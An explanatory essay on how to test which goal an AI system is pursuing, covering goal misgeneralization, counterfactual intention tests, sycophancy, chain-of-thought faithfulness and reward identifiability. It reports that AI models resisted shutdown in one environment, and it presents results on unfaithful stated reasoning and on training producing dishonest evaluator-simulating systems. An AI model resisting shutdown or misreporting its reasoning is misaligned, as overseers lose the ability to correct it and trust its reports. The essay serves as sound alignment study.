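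*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a related method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), to the coin agent. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. ACE compared images from these levels with images of rewarded and unrewarded situations in training, and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each, and the agent trained further using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

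The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random policy that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE agent that pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after a person chooses the coin | 71.7% |

The gain over the ordinary agent is clear, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is proprietary, and the results come from Aligned AI, the company that owns it. The paper emphasises that the agent received no new reward information in the altered levels, but the person's choice was new information about the goal. That choice supplied only a single bit, and the approach is attractive because people have to answer only the questions on which the candidate goals differ.

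Methods of this kind depend heavily on their unlabelled cases. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the mix rate as the share of those cases on which the candidate concepts disagree. DivDis works best when the concepts are statistically independent, which usually means a mix rate of about one half.

Suppose the hospital's archive has 100 records. Half are traceable and half are serious, but the two properties disagree on only 10 records. Two statistically independent heads that each withhold half the records would disagree on 50. If one head had mostly learned traceability and the other seriousness, they would have to make at least 40 errors between them to disagree that often. The method would therefore push the heads away from the concepts the tester wanted to find.

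Daniels and colleagues describe a version of ACE meant to avoid this by encouraging disagreement only where the heads already disagree most. The user sets a minimum mix rate. On six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 0.1 did better than the other methods when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it did best at true rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below that. So the user still needs a reasonable guess about how often the candidate goals disagree.

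*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested methods of this kind and found that they are also highly sensitive to the choice of learning algorithm, including the network's architecture and earlier training. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) On two standard image datasets, using the second-best learning algorithm reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Producing more hypotheses did not solve these problems. A tester therefore can't assume that adding more heads will eventually produce the missing candidate.

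### Searching for the situations where a system does worst

Another approach looks for situations in which the system does badly by the intended standard, whatever proxy is responsible. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build this search into training. Regret is the difference between the best possible result in a situation and the result that the agent achieves. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, such as one particular maze, it is

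$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected intended reward, with later rewards counting for less. A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has little regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, although nobody has told it that the corner is a proxy.

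Ordinary training instead maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall short of the best intended result by more than some amount $C$. They scale rewards so that results lie between 0 and 1. If distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, pursuing the proxy perfectly lowers the average result by at most $\alpha$. Real training reaches the optimum only approximately. If it can end at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may end at the proxy-following one.

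For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, they can add at most 0.01 to this policy's average loss. If 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and the policy's loss on each of them is more than 0.5, its average loss will exceed 0.45. The proof shows that ordinary training permits this outcome, but not how likely it is.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. In the main version of the theory, the policy can see the whole level, so one policy could in principle have zero regret in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture it meets after deployment. Its regret therefore stays low on levels that distinguish the candidate goals, even if those levels were rare in training.

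They tested the idea in three grid worlds similar to the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the training mixture in two of the worlds, and about 1 per cent in the third. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method they tried avoided the failure with 1 per cent distinguishing levels. The most flexible adversary could edit levels as well as select them. When they also gave it the true best result for each level, it produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing.

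In practice nobody knows the best possible result, so the adversary has to estimate it. One method used the highest reward the agent had obtained in that level. In a version of Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing levels, so this method underestimated regret in those levels and the adversary could miss them. With this estimate, training with the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

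A tester can also run the search without retraining the agent and use the levels with the highest regret as test cases. But high regret may mean only that a level is difficult, because the formula compares the agent with the best possible policy, not with what this agent could achieve. The search also requires a reliable reward in the unfamiliar levels. The hospital would need the developers' informed answer for every record it searched, and those answers are hard to obtain.

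### How a held-out test can mislead

The assistant could make all eight decisions correctly while following a goal that nobody listed, such as "avoid blame". To expose that goal, the tester would also have to vary whether anyone would discover a leak. This would raise the number of combinations from 8 to 16, and ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024.

Shah and colleagues point out that many features always stay fixed during training. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends in restaurants, as she liked. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic even though it knows that she now prefers video calls. They see anticipating every kind of variety that matters as a core difficulty. So passing the test rules out the listed goals that would have led to different decisions, but leaves open any goal that would have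 led to the same ones.

An unfamiliar situation can also make the system less competent. If the test records use a format that the assistant has never seen, it might withhold them all because it can't interpret them. It would then appear to protect patients in the traceable cases and to follow the diagnosis in the serious ones. The four combinations on which the candidate goals disagree help reveal this failure. Each goal calls for two releases and two refusals, so an assistant that withholds everything matches each goal half the time. The tester can also rewrite some ordinary training records in the new format and check that the assistant still sorts them correctly.

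Langosco and colleagues tested a formal check on competence in a small grid, based on their comparison of goal-directed and unoptimized behaviour. They constructed one set of paths to the goal's new position and another to its old one. The check gave a 0.9999 probability that the behaviour was goal-directed for both sets, and about 0.07 for paths that were mostly random. It can therefore detect lost competence, but it does not separate the intended goal from a proxy, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

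Finally, the tester may separate the original features but accidentally tie the correct answer to a new feature. Suppose 19 of 20 traceable test records come from villages, and 19 of 20 untraceable ones come from cities. An assistant that withholds every village record would get 38 out of 40 right. Almost all the evidence against that rule would come from the two exceptions, so the test needs many more of them, such as a city patient who was the only person of their age in a hospital ward, or a villager with a cold that half the village had caught. The tester can also change one fact in a record and compare the two versions, which keeps the village the same in both.

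## Counterfactual tests of what a system is acting for

A counterfactual test changes one fact, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. It shows which facts a decision depends on, and a well-chosen change can also show what the decision is for. Suppose Alice waters her plants so they will grow. If she learned they would grow anyway, she would stop. If she carried on, we would suspect some other reason, such as enjoying the garden.

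### The guaranteed-outcome test

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build a definition of intention on this idea. In their first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. This separates aims from side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would destroy it.

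An agent may also have several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose the donation costs her 5 and each benefit is worth 3, so donating leaves her 4 better off. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping her money would give her only 3, so she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, keeping her money would give her 6, so she would stop. The full definition therefore allows a tester to guarantee several outcomes, as long as no smaller set would be enough to change the agent's choice. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all of them. She does not intend to join the charity's mailing list, because guaranteeing that would not affect her decision.

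These calculations require us to know what each outcome is worth to the agent. For systems whose goals we don't know, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a causal model of the situation, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. Let $\Gamma$ be the system, treated as a function that takes a situation and returns a policy, and let $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ be the policy it follows. The tester chooses some outcomes $Y$ and fixes them at the values they would have had under $\pi$. The tester does this only in certain settings $W$, where a setting is one way that chance events could turn out. The system behaviourally intends those outcomes if

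$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}}),$$

where the right-hand side is its policy once the outcomes are fixed, and if no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would have changed its policy. The settings matter because luck can also produce an outcome. A spy who signals enemy submarines towards a minefield intends them to reach it when the signal gets through, but not when the signal is lost and they go there by chance.

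They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the one based on the agent's own preferences under two conditions. The system must choose a best policy in every altered situation, and it must switch to an alternative unless its old policy is strictly better. Real systems may fail the second condition. Once an outcome is guaranteed, the old action and the alternative may be equally good, and the system may carry on out of habit. Unchanged behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the system was not acting for that outcome, unless it had a positive reason to switch.

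### Applying the test to game agents and language models

In a simple case, Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the ordinary agent, so that getting it was practically guaranteed, but the agent still headed for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They caution that the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by their definition it intended to get the coin.

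The researchers also tried the definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had been trying to get the user medical help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple.

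In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence revealed what the instructions were for. Or GPT-4 may have already recognized this, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

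The conversations were only demonstrations, but Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, ran the test on 669 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user is struggling to save money. If the model suggests making a budget, the researchers ask again and add that the user already has one. The model passes if it then switches to another helpful suggestion or a neutral one. On the questions about helpfulness, GPT-4 passed 92 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 passed 16 per cent of the time, but 71 per cent when the prompt included two worked examples. The examples probably showed GPT-3.5 how to do the task rather than giving it a new goal, so a low score on this test may reflect incompetence.

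A second set of 915 scenarios tested whether models would do something slightly unethical, such as spreading rumours about a manager whose job the user wanted, when their assigned goal required it. A model scored if it chose the ordinary action at first and switched once it learned that the goal required the unethical one. Random answers would score 0.25. GPT-3.5 had the highest average, 0.38, and GPT-4 scored 0.27. The researchers concluded that none of the models consistently intended unethical means, but warned that the results could be biased because GPT-4 wrote the questions.

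### Changing the village record

For the hospital assistant, the tester starts with the village record and makes one change at a time. Almost everything about the patient stays the same, whereas the eight combinations in the held-out test compared different records. The table includes "avoid blame" as a third candidate goal because a system with that goal would have passed the held-out test.

| Change to the village record | "Prevent identification without consent" | "Withhold serious diagnoses" | "Avoid blame" |
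|---|---|---|---|
| None | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| The patient has signed a consent form | Release | Withhold | Release |
| The record is already public under the patient's name | Release | Withhold | Release |
| The disease is equally rare but trivial | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
| Nobody will ever find out who released the record | Withhold | Withhold | Release |

Once the patient has consented, releasing the record can't identify them without consent, so withholding it no longer serves the intended goal. The tester should include a researcher's request for the record in every version, so that the assistant has a reason to release it. The tester should also make a version with an irrelevant signed form, such as consent to physiotherapy. If the assistant releases the record in that version too, it is responding to signatures.

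In the publicity change, if a newspaper has already printed the whole record with the patient's name, withholding it no longer prevents identification. But an assistant that followed the rule "never release a traceable record without consent", whatever the result, would still withhold it. The developers might approve, since a hospital that releases a leaked record confirms that it is genuine. "Withhold serious diagnoses" could also be either a rule or an aim. It is listed in the table as a rule, but an assistant that aimed to keep serious diagnoses secret would have no reason to withhold one that everybody knew. The publicity change therefore separates aims from rules better than it separates privacy from seriousness.

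Swapping the diagnosis can easily change both how serious it is and whether the patient can be traced. If the tester replaced the rare disease with a cold, the patient would no longer be traceable, because half the village might have one. The replacement has to be trivial but just as rare, like an unusual and harmless skin condition.

The consent and diagnosis changes can also reveal mixed goals. An assistant that withholds only records that are both traceable and serious would release this one after either change. One that withholds any record that is traceable or serious would release it only after both changes, much as Alice stops donating only when two benefits are guaranteed. If an assistant still withholds the record after both changes, it is reacting to something else in the record.

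One pair of records isn't enough, because the assistant may be inconsistent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) uses McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two versions get different decisions. If consent had no effect, a difference in either direction would be equally likely. Suppose the tester adds consent to 40 records and ten decisions change, all from "withhold" to "release". With no effect, the chance of all ten going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.002.

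### Changes that should not matter

The assistant should also ignore changes that have nothing to do with privacy. Otherwise, it might respond to consent only because it responds to almost any change.

A tester can begin to decide which changes are relevant by using contextual integrity, a theory that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) vary three features that determine whether a flow is appropriate: the type of information, who receives it, and the conditions under which it is passed on. They built 100 basic situations for each feature and gave that feature five different values while holding the others fixed. In their example, Steve tells a close friend about his sexual orientation. If she then tells someone else, she violates his privacy, though the information is the same.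 For the hospital, the tester could vary whether the record goes to an outside researcher or to the patient's own doctor. The tester would still rely on the developers' informed answers to determine which variations ought to change the decision.

The prompts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) can be used to make irrelevant changes. They instruct a language model to alter one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather, or to remove one sentence of background. A privacy test also needs a check that the detail is actually irrelevant. The date of admission looks trivial, but it could identify the patient to a neighbour who remembers the day the ambulance came.

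The tester also needs to know how often the assistant's answer varies when the record is unchanged. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that language models' judgements about privacy changed even when the prompt was identical. Running the original record several times gives a baseline for measuring the effects of both relevant and irrelevant changes to the record.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used all three kinds of comparison. The researchers wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which two reasonable recommendations favoured different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and preventing harm, and tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on altered versions. On identical reruns, about 3 per cent of decisions differed from the model's usual answer. When the researchers reworded the phrases that expressed the values, the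 average stayed below 9 per cent, even with nearly every word changed, and the difference from the baseline was not statistically significant. The models changed their decisions far more often when the phrases were reversed, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other.

This is good evidence that the decisions depended on the content of the dilemmas rather than their wording, though it doesn't establish why the content mattered. Two other results limit how much a tester can rely on such tests. When Chandak and colleagues ran the original dilemmas on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases, so a tester should repeat the test on each new version. They also found no sign, among the 12 models in their main experiment, that a model's answers varied more on dilemmas that divided a panel of 25 physicians. An assistant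 that has refined its developers' value should hesitate over such cases, and consistent answers don't show that hesitation.

Detecting smaller effects requires many more cases. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 cases for each task. They had a language model read about 30 cases, propose facts that might influence the decisions, and write versions of the cases with each fact added or removed. The method found preferences that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as new ones. One model accepted job candidates 4 percentage points more often if they spoke better Spanish. Most testers would miss an effect of that size in a few dozen records. The method also produced some unlikely combinations, such as an applicant with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the oddity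 itself.

### Telling the assistant what its developers meant

Another test is to tell the assistant that its developers withheld the training records because someone could have identified the patients without their consent, and that the seriousness of the illness was irrelevant. If the assistant is trying to apply its developers' value, it should treat this as evidence about that value. It should then release records of serious illnesses that nobody could trace to a patient and withhold records of trivial ones that somebody could, even for kinds of record that the correction didn't mention. If its goal is only to withhold serious diagnoses, it learns something about its developers from the correction but has no reason of its own to change.

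Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an environment, built by the research group Palisade Research, in which AI models had resisted being shut down. The DeepMind team read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. We would expect this result from a system that had misunderstood its instructions, but also from one that gave some weight to staying switched on and more weight to explicit orders.

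A model may also defer to a correction merely out of sycophancy, an excessive tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models factual questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it seemed to come from a reliable source than when it was the user's own belief. They followed the user about as often whether or not they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer. These results suggest that the models were mostly giving too much weight to what they read, rather than trying to please the user.

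A model that resists suggestions doesn't necessarily distinguish good ones from bad ones. In a comparison that also included true claims, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better in a test that used only false corrections than in one that also used true ones.

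*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes counting the two kinds of change separately. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer to a question $x$, $\hat{y}_0$ the model's first answer and $\hat{y}_1$ its answer after feedback. The feedback is either $f_p$, which is pushback without new information, or $f_e$, which contains relevant evidence. The model yields without support on the questions in

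$$S_{\text{UY}} = \{x : \hat{y}_0(x) = y^*,\ \hat{y}_1(x; f_p) \neq y^*\},$$

and updates rationally on those in

$$S_{\text{RU}} = \{x : \hat{y}_0(x) \neq y^*,\ \hat{y}_1(x; f_e) = y^*\}.$$

Suppose the assistant sorts 40 test records correctly and 10 incorrectly. After a sound correction, it fixes 9 of its 10 mistakes. If it also abandons 30 of its 40 correct decisions when someone merely objects, we learn little from its willingness to accept the sound correction.

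Objections about values are harder to keep free of new evidence than objections about facts. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures deference to users, screens its prompts for new evidence because accepting such evidence, as a patient does with a doctor's diagnosis, is not sycophancy. But anything a developer says about what the developers meant is evidence about the intended value, even if it is surprising. The false corrections should therefore come from people with no authority over the assistant. For instance, a researcher who wants the village record could claim that the developers cared only about names. The tester can then attribute the same sentence to the developers, and can attribute a true correction to either source. The assistant should give more weight to the developers and notice when a claim conflicts with their written policy.

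An assistant that handles all of these corrections well might still have started with a proxy goal and separately learned to follow its developers' instructions. If so, it would go back to withholding serious diagnoses once the correction was no longer in its prompt. The tester should therefore give the assistant more records without the correction, and run this test last so that it doesn't influence the others. Failure is easier to interpret, because an assistant that understands the correction, accepts that it comes from the developers and still withholds every serious diagnosis probably isn't trying to apply their value.

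### What stated reasons are worth

A tester could also ask the assistant why it withheld the record. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and researchers have repeatedly found unfaithful ones.

One common experiment puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model reports using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. Planted hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings.

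Arcuschin and colleagues compared stated reasons with counterfactual results. When they changed one sentence about an applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses in which the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have found it reasonable.

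Stated reasoning is more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The assistant might need written steps to work out how many villagers match the patient's description, but it probably wouldn't need any to react to the word "cancer". Its explanation could therefore describe the identification problem accurately and omit what decided its response. Mentioning a value also doesn't prove that it was decisive. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested often acknowledged values on both sides of a dilemma but still chose the same side nearly every time.

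A stated reason is most useful as a prediction of how the system will behave. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says that a reasoning step is irrelevant if we can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar check that changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) prompts a language model to write new questions that test whether another model's answers follow its stated reasoning.

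If the assistant says it withheld the village record because only 300 people live there, the tester can move the patient to a city of three million where thousands have the same disease. If the assistant then withholds the record and gives a new reason, the size of the village did not decide the first case. The new reason may still point to a candidate goal that the tester hadn't considered.

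## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Each held-out record, changed fact or follow-up question can eliminate some candidate goals, but no finite number of these tests eliminates every goal except the intended one. The goal remains underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim under different assumptions, and a tester who knows the assumptions can sometimes arrange for one not to hold.

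### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The oldest version of this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not identify its reward function. Andrew Ng and Russell partly described the remaining ambiguity in 2000.

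Suppose the hospital assistant earns 1 point for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. If we double the points, the same decisions remain best. If no decision earns points, every decision is equally good, so the ones we observed are still optimal.

More observations don't remove the problem. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain, several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite. One way to construct such rewards is potential shaping, which turns a reward $R_1$ into another reward

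$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by taking action $a$. The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and the discount rate $\gamma$ determines how much value a reward loses for each step the agent waits.

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 while the assistant has a record open and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds 9 points when the assistant opens a record and subtracts 10 when it closes one. If it closes the record at the next step, the 10-point loss is discounted to 9 at the moment of opening, so the two cancel. Each further step with the record open subtracts 1 point, and the total still comes to zero. An assistant with this reward would make the same decisions as one without it, in every environment.

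Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. But some rewards agree only because the environment makes certain events impossible. In the coin game, for example, a reward function could assign any number to finishing at the wall without the coin, and the agent would behave the same until someone moved the coin.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything we compute from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. So if a complete log of the assistant's decisions is consistent with two goals, we can't use a pass rate or ranking based on that log to distinguish them either.

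Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer an encouraging reply. They distinguish ambiguity that more experiments can resolve from ambiguity in how we write the reward down, such as whether we double all the points. They show that an experimenter who can put the agent into any environment can identify the reward to within an error of $\epsilon$ in $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ experiments, where $d$ is the number of states. This is surprisingly few, because having ten times as many states adds only a fixed number of experiments.

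Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that choose somewhat randomly, taking slightly worse options fairly often and much worse ones rarely. We can infer how much such an agent values an option from how often it takes that option. We can then recover its reward up to a constant by observing it in two sufficiently different environments.

These replies support testing a system in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. A hospital can't build every environment, though. It can write records about invented villages, but it can't easily create a world in which the assistant is permanently free of supervision, or convince the assistant that it is in one. The replies also depend on the agent's reward staying the same across environments, and on the experimenter knowing how well the agent pursues it.

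### Training that rewards two goals equally

Developers have even less freedom during training, because they must choose the training situations before they know which proxies to worry about. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows what can result. It represents the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. A distribution shift $\sigma$ changes how some of the facts come about, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of distributions that training covers.

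A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if both have the same optimal policies throughout training:

$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde{U}}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S},$$

where $\Pi^*_U(\sigma)$ is the set of policies that maximize $U$ under $\sigma$. The hospital's training records satisfy this definition. Let $U$ give 1 point for each decision that fits "prevent identification without consent", and let $\tilde{U}$ give 1 point for each that fits "withhold serious diagnoses". On the two kinds of record in training, the same decisions earn full marks under both.

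By Lemma 1, training may then produce a system that misgeneralizes its goal if two further conditions hold. First, the objectives must diverge substantially somewhere, which means that in some situation every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ is very bad for $U$. Second, the training method must be one that may output any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions. Friedl and colleagues call such a method indifferent between those agents, and their definition depends partly on the developers not knowing which of the agents training will produce.

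The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly in every situation. In training, whatever is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is also optimal for $U$, so this agent gets a perfect score and the method may output it. Where the objectives diverge, the agent still pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly and scores very badly on $U$, so it misgeneralizes.

In the hospital, an assistant that withholds serious diagnoses would score 100 per cent in training. On a held-out test with equal numbers of all eight kinds of record, it would score 50 per cent, because it would score zero on the four kinds where the candidates disagree.

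Adding even one of those four kinds of record to training would remove this ambiguity, because the two objectives would no longer have the same optimal policies. This holds only if training reaches exactly optimal performance, as the lemma requires. Real training is only approximately optimal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that it may still produce a proxy goal if the records that separate the goals are rare enough.

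### Predicting the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues were mainly interested in honesty. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about facts that the people questioning it can't observe. Developers can't directly reward the system for correctly answering questions about those facts, so they reward it on questions they can check and hope that it will answer the others honestly too.

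Suppose the hospital trains its assistant to answer the question "Could someone identify this patient?" and a privacy officer grades each answer. All the training records are easy, and the officer never makes a mistake. Two goals then earn full marks:

- Give the answer that is most likely to be true.
- Give the answer that the officer would give.

After deployment, one record has no name but includes an exact date of admission. A local newspaper reported that only one ambulance came to the village that day, and described who was in it. The assistant has seen the newspaper and the officer hasn't. An assistant with the first goal says that someone could identify the patient, while an assistant with the second says that nobody could, because it predicts that the officer will think nobody could.

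The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favour any one agent over another if both perform optimally in training. The method may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof applies Lemma 1 to the goals of simulating the evaluator and being honest, which have the same optimal policies only as long as the evaluator is right.

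The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training records are traceable only through the date of admission, and that the officer marks all 50 as untraceable. Honest answers would earn 950 points, while answers that copied the officer's mistakes would earn 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, every agent that performs optimally under such feedback is dishonest. Perfectly correct feedback removes that guarantee, though an agent trained on it could still be dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage than predictable ones. If the officer had mislabelled 50 records at random, no assistant could have predicted which ones, so the truth would have remained its best guess at the officer's answer.

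This result affects tests as well as training. When the assistant releases a traceable record, the tester can ask it who might recognise the patient, to learn whether it missed the risk or disregarded it. This check only works if the assistant reports what it believes. If it instead gave the answer it predicted the tester expected, the tester would learn little about what it knew.

Another candidate goal, "withhold whatever the privacy officer would withhold", is very close to the intended value. It matches the developers' value wherever the officer is well informed, but it is still a proxy because the two can differ when the officer is missing a fact. To expose the proxy, a tester needs records that the officer gets wrong at first and would judge differently after an explanation.

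Among other simplifications, the theorem assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Friedl and colleagues mention that advanced systems may conceptualise the world differently from their developers, which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

### A known goal with unknown beliefs

Even if we knew the system's goal, its behaviour in a new situation would still depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to get well. They assume that the system is grounded, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each treatment are correct in its training environment.

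Patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can see which type a patient is. Only types 1 and 4 have well-controlled blood pressure. In training, treatment 0 works for types 3 and 4 (40 per cent of patients) and treatment 1 works for types 1, 2 and 4 (60 per cent), so the system prefers treatment 1.

The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure under control. Nobody has seen a patient of type 2, 3 or 5 with controlled blood pressure, so the system has to rely on its own model of how the disease works. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything in training:

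| Patient type | Blood pressure normally controlled | Works in training | Works with the second drug, model A | Works with the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | No | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | No | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
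| Share who get well on treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share who get well on treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system that uses model A will choose treatment 1, and one that uses model B will choose treatment 0, even though both have the same goal and behaved identically in training. An observer who saw the second system switch to treatment 0 might suspect it of having a bad goal, when it differs from the first only in its model of how blood pressure affects the disease.

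Sometimes an observer can still rule a choice out. The test is whether some alternative would look better to the system under every model that fits the observations. In the simplest case, where patients either get well or don't and the system has no other information about them, the observer can rule out treatment $d^*$ in favour of treatment $d$ exactly when

$$P_d(z, \text{well}) > P_{d^*}(z, \text{well}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

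Here $z$ stands for controlled blood pressure, and the probabilities come from training. The left-hand side counts the patients who had controlled blood pressure and got well on $d$, so it is the least that $d$ could achieve. The right-hand side is the most that $d^*$ could achieve, because it counts $d^*$'s known successes and assumes $d^*$ would also cure everyone whose blood pressure was never under control.

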